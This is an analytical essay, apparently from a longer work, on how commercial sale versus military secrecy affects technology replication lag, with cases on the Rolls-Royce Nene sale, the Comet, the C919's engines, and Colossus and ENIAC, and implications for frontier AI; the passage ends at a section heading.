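# Commercial sale and military secrecy: how each affects the speed at which technologies spread

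## How technologies spread, and why being on sale should matter

Writers on military power commonly hold that a technology spreads faster when it is sold to civilians than when a government keeps it classified. Railways are a standard example of a technology that spread quickly, and stealth aircraft of one that spread slowly. If the claim is right, a developer that sells a powerful technology loses part of its lead, and a government that wants to stay ahead has a reason to keep such technology off the market.

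Artificial intelligence has made this a practical matter, because the leading AI companies sell their products without disclosing how they make them. Customers use a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) through an app or through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model running on the developer's computers. The developer withholds the weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

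### Using a technology and being able to make it

"Spread" can mean two things, and people arguing about AI often switch between them. Spread of use is how quickly people, firms or states adopt a technology, whoever makes it. Replication lag is the time between the first working version of a technology and a rival's own version with comparable performance.

Vietnam had as many personal computers per head in 1994 as the United States had in 1980, according to *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization. Vietnam's use of computers therefore lagged by 14 years, which we can calculate without knowing who built the machines. Measuring replication lag, however, requires dating a rival's product. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *Losing the War of the Future*, Paul Scharre (2026) of the Center for a New American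 Security, a Washington think tank, cites an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best models of any kind. That estimate depends on which tests one accepts as showing comparable performance, a problem that does not arise when counting computers.

The difference between a customer who depends on a supplier and a rival with its own version matters most when relations with the supplier worsen, because the customer can then lose access.

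### How long use takes to spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides a baseline for how quickly the use of technologies spreads. It covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to personal computers and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention.

The dates behind that average are estimates. As Comin and Hobijn (2008) explained in a draft of the paper, they worked backwards from the shape of each country's curve. Use of a new technology climbs steeply and then levels off, so a curve that is still steep points to a late start. In the simplified form that Fink and colleagues give, the equation is

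y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of the amount in use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The term β₁ captures how heavily a country uses the technology. Comin and Hobijn took β₂ and β₃ from American data, then looked for the D that best fitted each other country. For steam and motor ships, counting from an American steamboat patent of 1788, they arrived at 1813 for the United States (a lag of 25 years), 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The method does not always work. In nearly a third of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology it yielded an adoption date more than ten years before the invention itself, and they dropped those pairs.

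Fink and colleagues extended the exercise to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found a similar average, 41 years. But ships took 119 years, personal computers 14, the internet 6 and 4G mobile networks 2, though for 4G they counted people within reach of a network, not people using one. Solar power took 56 years from the first silicon cell, and electric cars took 37 from a General Motors prototype. Nearly all of the technologies had civilian buyers, so being on sale cannot by itself explain these differences.

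In the Comin and Hobijn draft, technologies also arrived 4.3 years faster for each decade later they were invented, and this trend was much the same before and after 1950. From the dates alone, we should expect use of a 1940s weapon to spread about twenty years more slowly than use of a 1990s consumer product. None of these figures measures replication, so a country that imported all its locomotives still counts as having adopted the railway.

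### Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory

The best-known explanation of why military innovations spread at different speeds is adoption-capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz set out in a 2010 book. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) applies it to AI. The theory starts with what an innovation requires of its adopters.

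One requirement for adopting a technology is money. The more each unit costs, especially in hardware, the fewer states can afford it. Cost depends partly on whether the technology has a commercial basis or only a military one. Erik Lin-Greenberg says in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a 2024 lecture course at MIT, that commercial technology is open and cheaper, and that lower costs allow more experimentation.

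The other demand is organisational. Some innovations fit the way a military already works. Others require it to change its idea of its main task, or threaten the standing of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but, being the best in the world with battleships, used it mainly to send up planes that spotted for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship, and they turned the carrier into a floating airfield. Lin-Greenberg's slides combine the two demands in a grid:

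| | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Little organisational change** | Fast spread: chemical weapons | Medium: nuclear weapons |
| **Much organisational change** | Medium: blitzkrieg, suicide bombing | Slow: carrier warfare |

The longer an innovator keeps its monopoly, the more power it gains. Latecomers, for their part, find adoption cheaper.

The Pentagon's current attempt to adopt AI illustrates the organisational half of the theory. Jake Steckler (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, used the case of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks, among them cultural inertia, bureaucratic process, testing requirements and oversight. An organisation can gain access to the technology well before it overcomes such bottlenecks. Scharre notes that the Defense Department has given three million people access to language models on its networks, and that more than a million have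 used them, but the department still has to change how its forces plan and fight. This half of the theory has critics too. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Andrea and Mauro Gilli objected that Horowitz had judged the flexibility of terrorist groups by their age, when size would have been the better measure.

### The claim about commerce

Horowitz argues that technologies with only military purposes tend to spread more slowly than those driven by commercial incentives. His example of fast spread is the nineteenth-century railway, which let armies mass and move as they never could before. Merchants wanted goods shipped quickly, so dense rail networks were built around the world, and no country could keep a lasting advantage in railways. Stealth, the set of techniques that make an aircraft hard to detect by radar, is his example of a technology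 that spreads slowly.

The railway and stealth examples are both weaker evidence than they seem. The railway is among the slowest technologies in the Comin and Hobijn draft, taking about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample. This is compatible with Horowitz's account, because he is writing about the leading powers and notes that all of Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time. But that means the railway spread fast among rich industrial neighbours, who might have copied one another quickly in any case. For stealth, Horowitz lists a high unit cost and great complexity alongside its purely military use, so any of the three could explain its slow spread. Gilli and Gilli attribute it mostly to complexity. Horowitz also calls stealth an outlier, harder to copy than other military technologies of the past few hundred years.

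Horowitz cites the 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* for the general claim, but the book does not settle the matter. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, its main cases are British naval innovations around 1900, carrier warfare, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. These differ greatly in cost and in the organisational change they require, but none was a product with a civilian market, so they provide little evidence of how such a market affects the spread of a technology.

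### Two futures for military AI, and what came after

In 2018 Horowitz did not know whether AI would spread quickly or slowly, and he outlined both possibilities. He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

In the scenario he calls dual-use, the AI that matters to militaries is similar to the AI that civilians use. Companies elsewhere copy it quickly because they can profit from it, and developers make copying easier by publishing their work, as Google did when it opened its TensorFlow software to the public in 2015. Companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore become leaders or fast followers. Competition resembles the many-sided contest over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. Since nobody stays ahead on quality for long, militaries compete on numbers and on how well they organise.

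In the other scenario, the most important military uses have no civilian counterparts. His main candidate is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Even image recognition, which has civilian uses, may need hardening against jamming and deception before a military can rely on it. Rivals would then have to steal the technology or reverse-engineer it from what they could observe. Leads would last longer, and competition would be confined mostly to the United States, China and Russia.

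Computing power affects how fast AI spreads, whether it is sold commercially or kept secret by militaries. Horowitz expected AI to spread slowly, through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage, if training remained too expensive for companies in most countries.

Today's frontier models fit neither scenario well. They are commercial products, but the trained model, the part a rival would most want, stays on the developer's machines. Horowitz reasoned that a trained algorithm is software, cheap to run and easy to pass on, but this applies only to those who have a copy, which API customers do not. The dual-use scenario therefore seems sound for the spread of use but much less certain for replication.

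By 2025 Horowitz had shifted his emphasis to adoption. He told Jordan Schneider of the ChinaTalk podcast that it was a mistake to look for the AI equivalent of the stealth bomber or the nuclear weapon, since AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that adds to national power both directly and through economic growth. A country can make a technical breakthrough without its government putting it to use. He worried that American companies would lead the world while their own government lagged, and that China might develop the technology later but adopt it faster.

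Scharre made a similar argument in June 2026 but went further, concluding that the United States no longer has a discernible advantage in drones or AI and will not be able to gain one. He argues that because the commercial sector develops AI and no government holds it as a closely guarded secret, every military and armed group will soon have tools like those the US military used against Iran. Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models (distillation). The advantage then depends on who adopts the technology first. Scharre cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that in land wars from 1956 to 1992 the gap in military technology between the two sides averaged less than three years. He still thinks delay is worthwhile, because holding back the most advanced models might extend a three-month lead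 to 18 months, which the military could use to adapt.

The argument is weak where it moves from "commercial" to "spreads quickly". By his own account, the Chinese companies benefit from being able to query the American models, and commercial sale matters here because it usually brings that access. They would have less to work with if the models were sold only to vetted customers, and just as much if a government ran them and opened them to everyone.

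### How a sale can shorten a lead, and how it can lengthen one

Selling a technology speeds its use almost by definition. The effect on replication lag is less obvious, because some consequences of a sale shorten the lag and others lengthen it.

Selling a product helps imitators most obviously by letting them examine it. A buyer can take an engine apart, measure it and test it until it fails. How much the buyer learns depends on how much of the achievement is visible in the finished product rather than in how it was made. A rival can't take apart an AI model offered through an API, but can still study its answers.

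A sale also proves that there is demand. Before anyone has sold a given product, a rival who wants to build one must persuade investors or a ministry that it is possible and worth the money. Afterwards, the rival can cite the seller's revenue as evidence. This is Horowitz's point about the profit motive. Would-be imitators of a secret programme have no sales figures to cite, even if they suspect that the programme exists.

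Technologies also spread through the people who work with them. Products in wide use need operators, repairers and engineers who build on them, and some of these people later work for competitors or start their own firms. Something similar can happen without any sale, though a market trains far more people than a weapons programme does. According to the *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review, Horowitz expected nuclear weapons to become easier to acquire as the number of scientists with nuclear experience grew.

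Suppliers also help technologies spread, because a large market supports makers of parts and machine tools who will sell to the leader's rivals. Small military drones grew out of the hobby market, and Scharre says Ukraine now makes four million drones a year. In the Schneider interview, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, said the Ukrainian supply chain was still full of Chinese parts.

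Drones also show how selling a technology can help the seller stay ahead. The Chinese company DJI dominates the hobby market. Scharre says that cheap drones rely on no special technology, and that the United States, with 140 times Ukraine's economic output, should be able to make them in huge numbers. Yet the US Army is acquiring only 50,000. American-made drones cost far more than Chinese ones and often contain Chinese components. Scharre blames a defence industry accustomed to making expensive weapons in small numbers, which is surely a large part of the explanation. But DJI, like any successful seller, also had revenue to spend on its next model and enough volume to bring costs down. A developer who keeps a technology secret gets neither unless a government pays.

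Buyers may also stop trying to build their own, because developing a substitute is slow and expensive and seems wasteful while a good product is available at a fair price. Nuclear weapons are a parallel case, although the United States offered protection rather than a product. Many states able to build a bomb chose to ally with it instead, according to the *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of Horowitz's book. This effect lasts only as long as buyers trust the supply. If a seller cuts them off or threatens to, they have a reason to develop a substitute.

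### Why a raw comparison misleads

Comparing the replication lags of technologies that were sold with those of technologies that were secret could mislead, because governments do not classify things at random. They classify weapons, and advanced weapons tend to be expensive, complicated and of little use to anyone but governments, so rivals might take a long time to copy them even with the documents in hand.

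Comparing a classified technology with one on open sale can overstate how much secrecy slows rivals. Suppose rivals needed 20 years to match a classified bomber and 5 to match an airliner on open sale. If they would have needed 17 years to match the bomber even without classification, secrecy accounts for only 3 years of the 15-year difference.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. States spend the most on matching the weapons they fear most, and they use spies to learn how to build them, as the Soviet Union did for the atomic bomb. A short lag may therefore reflect the rival's effort, and secrecy may have delayed the rival more than it appears from the dates. Companies also choose what to sell, and a firm that knows its product is hard to imitate can sell it with less worry.

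Few studies have large samples that might resolve this. In *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, Schmid (2017) observed that nearly all scholars agreed that modern military technology diffuses poorly, but hardly any had tested this beyond case studies. He used patents held by organisations that serve the defence sector, and citations between patents, to measure how much later inventions drew on military ones. After controlling for other influences, he found no statistically significant difference in diffusion between military and civilian technologies. Whether a government agency or a firm held the military patent made no difference either.

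This result counts against the usual view, but its scope is limited. Citations track how knowledge flows into new inventions, not whether anyone uses a technology or a rival has built a working copy. The comparison also leaves out the most secret military work, because anyone can read a published patent. Still, the result suggests that military purpose and secrecy may have separate effects, and that purpose may matter less than people assume once the knowledge is public. The most useful cases for isolating the effect of secrecy are those in which the same technology existed in a secret version and a public one, or moved from one to the other while rivals were trying to catch up.

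## Jet engines and airliners

Between December 1946 and January 1948, Britain shipped 55 jet engines to the Soviet Union. By October 1949, Soviet fighter squadrons were flying with near-exact copies of the more powerful type, the Rolls-Royce Nene. The Nene had been on Britain's secret list, so this is one of the few cases where a technology moved from secrecy to sale while a rival was trying to catch up.

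A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas rush out of the back, which pushes the aircraft forward. On its way out, the gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The British engines that went to Russia had centrifugal compressors, in which a spinning wheel flung the air outwards. An axial-flow compressor pushes the air straight back through rows of small blades. It is more efficient but harder to build, and all large jet engines now have one.

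### The sale of the Nene and Derwent

In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union ordered Nenes and Derwents, a smaller Rolls-Royce engine. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the Soviets made no informal inquiry first and threatened that a refusal would end British hopes of buying Soviet timber. Clement Attlee's government was short of money and had offered to sell any Royal Air Force aeroplane to any country that could pay. The Air Ministry saw little danger, because Rolls-Royce was already working on far more powerful engines and expected to stay well ahead of its customers. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, disagreed. He burst out at one meeting, "How mad we are!", and warned Attlee that the Soviets might be making copies in as little as three to five years.

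The Soviets also asked for the right to manufacture the engines, and Britain refused. A. R. W. Low, a junior minister at the Ministry of Supply, later told Parliament that once an engine was on the "open list", anyone could publish its characteristics and performance, but the drawings, manufacturing data and "know-how" normally stayed secret (Hansard, 1953). In July 1946 the government classified the manufacturing rights to all jet engines. It also withheld the export licence for the engines themselves for some months on security grounds, then gave way in the autumn under Soviet pressure.

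The Labour government that made the sale described it as routine. John Freeman, Low's predecessor, said in Hansard (1948) that the Nene had gone onto the open list in the normal way once its development was far enough along, and that refusing a licence would have contradicted general export policy.

Britain sold 25 Nene engines. Flight International's report of Low's speech gave 35 Nenes and 30 Derwents, but Hansard records Low as saying 25 Nenes. George Strauss, the Minister of Supply, stated in Hansard (1948) that Rolls-Royce received permission to sell 10 Nenes in September 1946 and another 15 in March 1947. In Hansard (1951) he gave the full order as 25 Nene Mark I and 30 Derwent Mark V engines, which matches the total of 55 that ministers gave every time they were asked.

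The Soviet Union also sent two inspectors, who checked the final assembly, testing and packing of the engines between March and October 1947. Strauss confirmed their role in a written answer in Hansard (1948). This was normal procedure for an export order. It gave the inspectors several months at the end of the production line, but the stages they were sent to check come after the difficult work of making the parts.

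Soviet engineers copied the Nene quickly. Vladimir Klimov's design bureau received orders to reverse-engineer it for mass production. By Low's account, a prototype of the MiG-15 fighter was flying on a Nene in July 1948, and the aircraft reached squadrons in October 1949, by which time factories were producing the copied engine in quantity. The Soviets also copied the Derwent, as the RD-500, and used it in two lesser-known fighters.

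In 1950 the MiG-15 appeared over Korea. It was 100 miles an hour faster in level flight than the American F-80C, and only the F-86 could match it. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet engine was a marked improvement on the one Britain had sold and better than any jet engine the United States had.

### How much time the sale saved

Duncan Sandys, the Conservative Minister of Supply, told the Commons in April 1953 that the sale had cut Britain's technical lead by about two years (Hansard, 1953). Two months later, Low said that Britain had been about five years ahead in 1946 and that by 1949 its lead in this type of engine was three years or less.

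These figures are consistent with the dates. A five-year lead in 1946 implies that, without outside help, the Soviets would have matched that year's British engines in about 1951. They had an equivalent engine in service by late 1949.

The five-year estimate is the weak point, because neither minister said who had made it or how, and nobody could observe when the Soviets would have built such an engine unaided. Both men were also using the figure against the Labour Party, whose government had approved the sale. There is much better evidence that the Soviets copied the Nene. Nigel Birch, an air minister, reported in Hansard (1951) that parts captured from MiG-15s came from copies of the Nene, some of which had been developed to give more thrust.

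Labour members argued that the Soviets could have managed without the sale because they had German technology. The Red Army had captured Messerschmitt jet prototypes at the end of the war, and Emanuel Shinwell, a minister at the time of the sale, doubted that the Nene contained anything the Soviets could not have obtained from sources they already controlled. Another member said that the Ministry of Supply's own experts had thought the Soviets could learn nothing new from the engines.

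Low replied that the Soviets had an airframe ready for a fast engine and chose the Nene copy over everything else available. "Otherwise, why did they use it?" he asked. This seems to me a good answer for the MiG-15. It agrees with an article by the Canadian museum body Ingenium, *Hold on to your shovel, it's time to clear the snow!*, which says that no Soviet-designed engine of the time compared with the Nene. The Soviets might eventually have achieved the same result with German engines, but it would have taken them longer.

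The German work probably mattered more for the next generation of engines. At the May Day parade of 1954, Western spies in Red Square filmed large new Soviet bombers with axial-flow engines, which looked far more powerful than Britain's best axial-flow engine, the Rolls-Royce Avon. Britain had never sold the Soviets an engine of that kind. Low found no evidence for the claim that the Nene had diverted Soviet engineers from axial-flow designs, and the bombers suggest that any diversion was short. The sale therefore saved the Soviet Union time on one generation of engines, when it happened to be arming for a war in which those engines were used.

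Much of the credit for the copy also belongs to Soviet engineers, because Britain had not given them the manufacturing drawings. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* states that the Soviet Union received technical documentation with the engines. This is consistent with Low's account if the documentation consisted of handbooks for running and maintaining them. The museum adds that the Soviets used their own production technology. Their first version of the Nene, the RD-45, had trouble with its metals, and they had to redesign it to suit the alloys they could make. Klimov's bureau then enlarged the combustion chambers and the turbine to produce the VK-1, which took in 45 kilograms of air a second, compared with 41 for the Nene.

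The earlier Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber helps separate the effect of selling the Nene from the effect of having one to copy. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in Siberia. The Soviets kept them, took them apart and produced copies in three years. Nobody had sold them a B-29, and the aircraft had no civilian market, yet copying it took about as long as copying the Nene. In both cases a country with a large aircraft industry and a strong motive had a working example, and that seems to be what mattered. The Nene sale is good evidence that handing over an engine could shorten a lead, but it is weaker evidence about commerce as such, since the buyer was a single government that wanted an engine for its fighters.

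### The Comet dispute

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet with a real civilian market. In May 1952, the British Overseas Airways Corporation used it to start the first scheduled jet passenger service, from London to Johannesburg, and cut the journey from 36 hours to 23. Airlines around the world wanted to buy the second version, which de Havilland planned to power with the Avon engine. No American jetliner was likely to carry passengers before 1957.

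The United States tried to stop the exports. *We are not concerned who the buyer is* (Engel, 2000) explains that Soviet bombers lacked the range and power to hit the continental United States because they had no engine of the Avon's type. American officials feared that Communist agents would steal an Avon from an airline with lax security and that Soviet factories would copy it, as they had copied the Nene. They also claimed a right to be consulted under a 1949 Anglo-American agreement covering technology developed partly with American help.

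Winston Churchill's cabinet thought it could sell the Comet and still protect its engine by giving nobody the chance to take one apart. No aircraft powered by or carrying a Comet engine could fly over Communist territory. For an engine's first 18 months, British technicians would do all its scheduled maintenance, on British territory. Spare engines would travel in British ships, and any that had to be kept in a foreign country would be stored in a building that the British owned and supervised. Officials considered chaining the spares to the floor and giving the key to the embassy, but decided that this was excessive.

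The American government did not trust airlines to put security before profit, but its own motives were mixed. One of its negotiators admitted to the British ambassador that the American aircraft industry, which would gain time to catch up, was putting pressure on his side. Britain needed foreign currency. It pointed out that the Pentagon was planning to supply European air forces with fighters that had similar engines, and the British considered those air forces full of Communist sympathisers. One British analyst thought that giving such engines to the Italian air force would be riskier than landing a Comet in Red Square.

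The argument lasted nearly two years. Jeffrey Engel, the leading historian of the dispute, argues that it strained London's view of its American ally. Daniel Williamson, reviewing Engel's *Cold War at 30,000 Feet*, which covers both the Nene and the Comet, suggested that Engel may overestimate the damage, since none of these quarrels became a real crisis.

The dispute eventually became irrelevant. A Comet broke up shortly after leaving Calcutta in 1953, and another shortly after leaving Rome in January 1954. When a third was lost in the same way a few months later, Britain grounded the fleet. Investigators traced the disasters to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin. By then the Soviets had shown with the May Day bombers that they could build powerful axial-flow engines without an Avon to copy.

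### How jet airliners spread

Britain lost its lead in airliners while de Havilland was redesigning the Comet. The Soviet airline Aeroflot put the Tupolev Tu-104 into service in September 1956, and for two years it was the only jet airliner carrying passengers. The improved Comet 4 began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958. Three weeks later Pan American started flying the larger Boeing 707 from New York to Paris.

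The Soviet Union began jet passenger service a little over four years after Britain, and the United States began about six and a half years after Britain. Both countries' first jet airliners came out of military programmes, not from buying a Comet and copying it. Tupolev based the Tu-104 on its Tu-16 bomber. Boeing developed the 707 alongside a tanker for the US Air Force, and the first 707s used a civilian version of the engine in the B-52 bomber. Sales of the 707 itself probably mattered more to Boeing than sales of the Comet, because airline orders justified improving the aircraft and building it in large numbers.

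Airlines adopted jets quickly once a reliable one was on sale. The Australian airline Qantas was flying 707s in 1959 and Air India in 1960, and by the late 1960s jets carried most of the world's airline passengers. Few of the countries whose airlines flew jets could have built a jet airliner. An airline needed money, trained crews, long enough runways and a supply of spare parts, and manufacturers were eager to help with most of these.

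Far fewer countries learned to make large jetliners, and some makers later dropped out. The aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia told a US congressional commission in February 2025 that the "club" of large-jetliner makers had three members: Airbus, Boeing and the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) (*Richard Aboulafia Testimony*). He counted COMAC because of its C919, which has 150 to 170 seats and competes directly with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. It seems that the use of jetliners followed the commercial pattern, while the ability to make them spread much more slowly.

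Britain had been interested in China long before this. Engel's *Controlling Globalism's Reach* describes how British manufacturers, having lost the Comet's lead, looked for a market without American competitors in the 1960s and chose China. They had some early success there, but it did not last.

### The C919 and its engine

Chinese airlines have used Western jet engines for decades, and Chinese workers have maintained them. GE Aerospace, the American engine maker, co-founded a training centre in Sichuan that has taught more than 17,000 mechanics since 1996. A repair shop in Chengdu, set up in 1999 and backed by Air China, is now licensed to service the newest engines from CFM International, a joint venture between GE and the French company Safran. Air China has operated six generations of CFM engines, according to GE Aerospace.

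The C919 still uses a foreign engine, the LEAP-1C. China certified the aircraft in September 2022, and it carried its first commercial passengers in May 2023. It relies on foreign suppliers for many parts besides the engine. Bank of America analysts, cited by ch-aviation, estimated that 48 of its suppliers are American.

In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department suspended the export licences of several COMAC suppliers. Air Data News described this as retaliation for China's restrictions on exports of rare earths and magnets. The suspension lasted about five weeks and covered the LEAP-1C and the CF34, the GE engine in COMAC's smaller C909. Bruno reported in *GE Confirms Engines Again Delivered To China* that GE had confirmed by 7 July that deliveries had resumed.

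COMAC delivered 15 C919s in 2025. Its initial target was 75 (South China Morning Post), which it reportedly cut to 25 during the year (Chen, *C919 Deliveries Fall Short Despite Reported Cuts To Production Target*). In March 2025 the company told suppliers that it would have the capacity to make 100 in 2026 (Gulf Times), but by January 2026 it was aiming for about 28. It delivered 11 in the first nine months of 2026, bringing total deliveries to 43 (Global Times, *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level*, 2026).

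| Year | Early plan | Later target | C919s delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 75 | 25 | 15 |
| 2026 | 100 | 28 | 11 by the end of September |

A five-week interruption cannot explain a shortfall of 60 aircraft. An unnamed person quoted by the South China Morning Post said that adding even one jet to the delivery queue takes a lot of planning, since every bolt, wire and system has to arrive. The supply problem continues. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*, published in December, reports that COMAC's deliveries across all its models fell 35 percent and attributes the fall to trade tensions that restricted access to Western engines and avionics.

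China intends to replace the LEAP-1C with the CJ-1000A, from the state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China. The engine has completed most of its certification tests, many of them on the ground or in chambers that simulate high altitude, and its developers hope for approval in 2027 or 2028. Yu (2026) gives this as the latest timetable in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha that draws on South China Morning Post reporting.

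The CJ-1000A will need more than its own approval to enter airline service. Changing the engines on a certified airliner counts as a major redesign, so COMAC will have to fly the C919 with the new engine and show again that the aircraft's structure, wing and flight controls behave as they should. Regulators will also examine whether the factory can produce the engine consistently. The developers want it to burn 7 percent less fuel than the LEAP-1C, but airlines will find out whether it does only after flying it on real routes.

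### What a buyer cannot learn from an engine

China's long dependence on foreign engines seems odd, given its repair shops and thousands of trained mechanics. If the Soviet Union could learn to build its own jet engines after buying 55, why couldn't China do so after decades of buying, operating and overhauling them?

Much of the answer is in parts such as the turbine blades. In a modern airliner engine, the gas reaching the first row of blades is hotter than the melting point of their metal. The blades survive because cool air flows through narrow passages inside them and out of tiny holes, and because a thin ceramic coating insulates them. Each blade is also cast from a nickel alloy as a single crystal, so it has none of the internal boundaries along which hot metal tends to fail.

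A buyer can cut open a turbine blade, map its cooling passages and identify the elements in the alloy, but learns much less about how to make one. A manufacturer has to control how quickly the metal cools along the blade's length, make a ceramic core that holds its shape in molten metal and can be dissolved afterwards, and apply the coating so that it does not flake off after a few thousand flights. The original manufacturer found the settings for each step by trial and error, ruining many blades, and a rival with a perfect blade to study still has to do the same.

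A copyist also lacks the original manufacturer's test data. The manufacturer has run engines until they broke, so it knows which dimensions must be exact and which were simply convenient. Without that knowledge, a copyist has to reproduce everything to the same tolerance or guess. Certification makes this gap expensive, because the regulator wants evidence that the specific engine being certified keeps working through ice, large amounts of water and bird strikes. The LEAP's test results would not count for a copy even if China had them.

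Mechanics who service engines learn a good deal about how parts wear and how to inspect them, but they do not need to know how to cast a turbine blade. When they find a worn blade, they usually fit a new one from the manufacturer or repair the old one by an approved method.

In the 1953 debate the Labour member George Wigg made almost exactly this argument about the Nene. The real secret was the "know-how", he said, and the Russians "could not get that even if they got the engine." The know-how did not come with the engine, but this protected Britain less than he expected. The Nene had a centrifugal compressor and a single-stage turbine, and a good aircraft industry of the time could make its parts. The Soviets used their own methods where they lacked British ones, and changed the design where the metal gave trouble. The missing knowledge would have saved them perhaps a year or two of work.

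In 1975 China bought a licence to manufacture the Rolls-Royce Spey, a military turbofan from the 1960s. Britain had refused to sell the Soviets a licence for a Rolls-Royce engine. Chinese factories built a few Speys early on, but a version made entirely in China was not ready until the early 2000s, partly because there was no aircraft to put it in. Still, even with legal access to the drawings of an older engine, China took more than twice as long to make it on its own as the Soviets had taken to copy the B-29 and the Nene combined.

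The standard for success has also risen. A fighter engine in 1949 could be useful even if it needed frequent overhauls, and the Soviet air force both bought the engines and decided whether they were good enough. An airliner engine has to run for thousands of flights between major repairs and burn no more fuel than its competitors, or airlines will lose money on it, so a crude version of the LEAP would be of little use to COMAC.

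The Soviet Union and China also differed in motive. The Soviet Union asked for a small batch of engines in 1946, and by March 1948 Britain had cut off further supplies. China could keep buying good engines, so for a long time its airlines had no reason to want an untested domestic one. The 2025 suspension weakened the case for relying on imports. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, said that the CJ-1000 series was meant to guarantee a supply of engines rather than replace every imported one, and that China's need for its own engine went far beyond commercial use.

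Even so, the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, concluded in a study of the aircraft business around 1990 that much of the industry's know-how spreads rapidly through product sales, patents, licensing and publications, and that no firm could keep a lead indefinitely in any one area. But the study was about established manufacturers. A firm that already casts its own turbine blades can look at a competitor's engine and see what is different. China, by contrast, has had to learn to make such engines while also trying to match a particular one.

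The first LEAP engines entered airline service in 2016. If China's CJ-1000A is certified in 2027 or 2028 and performs as planned, the replication lag will be at least 11 years at certification and longer by the time the engine carries passengers. By comparison, the Soviet Union had a copy of the Nene in its squadrons less than three years after the first Nenes arrived.

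## Computers and the transistor

Britain and the United States both built large electronic calculating machines during the Second World War. Britain kept Colossus secret into the 1970s, while the US Army publicised ENIAC in 1946. Neither machine was for sale, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of secrecy from that of commerce. The two are mixed together in the jet engine cases.

### Colossus and ENIAC

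Tommy Flowers and his team at the British Post Office built Colossus to help the codebreakers at Bletchley Park break German teleprinter messages. It used vacuum tubes, glass valves that switch a current on and off very quickly. After the war, Britain destroyed eight of the ten machines and ordered Flowers to hand over all his documents to GCHQ, the codebreaking agency. According to Silicon UK's *GCHQ Releases Unseen Photos Of WW2 Colossus Computer*, GCHQ kept using the technology until the early 1960s, so it had a practical reason to keep it secret.

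The secret of Colossus came out in stages. *Reckoners*, a history of early computing, dates the first public mention to a 1970 paper by I. J. Good. Randell (2012) recalls publishing limited information in 1972 about Alan Turing's part in the codebreaking machines. He also asked the prime minister, Edward Heath, to release more, but Heath refused because the operation still had "important current implications" (BBC, *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*). In July 1975 the Cabinet Office relented and let Randell interview the engineers and write a paper, provided that he described Colossus as a computer and left out the codebreaking (Williams, 2018, *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project*). The government took many more years to disclose what the machine was for.

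The US Army paid the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School to build ENIAC, which calculated firing tables for artillery. In October 1945, before ENIAC was fully working, participants in a meeting at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory proposed to declassify the machine's logical and operational characteristics completely as soon as it ran. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, attributes this openness to a belief that the armed forces would need a large industry and many researchers to make use of computers. He contrasts it with the attitude of the British and Soviet militaries.

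ENIAC's operators had to rewire it for each new problem. Its designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, were already planning a successor, EDVAC, which would keep its instructions in memory, where a user could change them easily. Nearly all later computers share this stored-program design. The mathematician John von Neumann described it in a 101-page "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC". Herman Goldstine distributed the report on 30 June 1945, although he was the security officer on the classified ENIAC project, according to a summary published by EPFL, the Swiss technical university. So many people read it that Army patent lawyers ruled its basic ideas unpatentable, which left anyone free to use them. In July and August 1946 the Moore School also taught the design to 28 experts in an eight-week course (History of Information's *The Moore School Lectures Inspire the Construction of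 Early Stored-Program Computers*).

Stored-program machines soon followed on both sides of the Atlantic:

| Machine | Builder | First ran | Link to the EDVAC work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester "Baby" | University of Manchester | June 1948 | Max Newman kept in touch with American designers |
| BINAC | Eckert and Mauchly's company | March 1949 | Both men had worked on EDVAC |
| EDSAC | University of Cambridge | May 1949 | Maurice Wilkes attended the Moore School course |
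| SEAC | US National Bureau of Standards | 1950 | Followed the EDVAC design |
| IAS machine | Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton | 1951 | Von Neumann led the project |
| EDVAC | University of Pennsylvania | 1952 | The machine the draft described |

EDVAC came last, partly because Eckert and Mauchly had left in March 1946 in a dispute over patents. The British had a working version of the American idea before the Americans did, so there was no replication lag. Von Neumann's group then also circulated the plans of the IAS machine, and other laboratories built at least five closely related machines, including ILLIAC, MANIAC and JOHNIAC. The people who had the design gave it away, so its spread did not depend on a sale.

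### What the Colossus engineers could take with them

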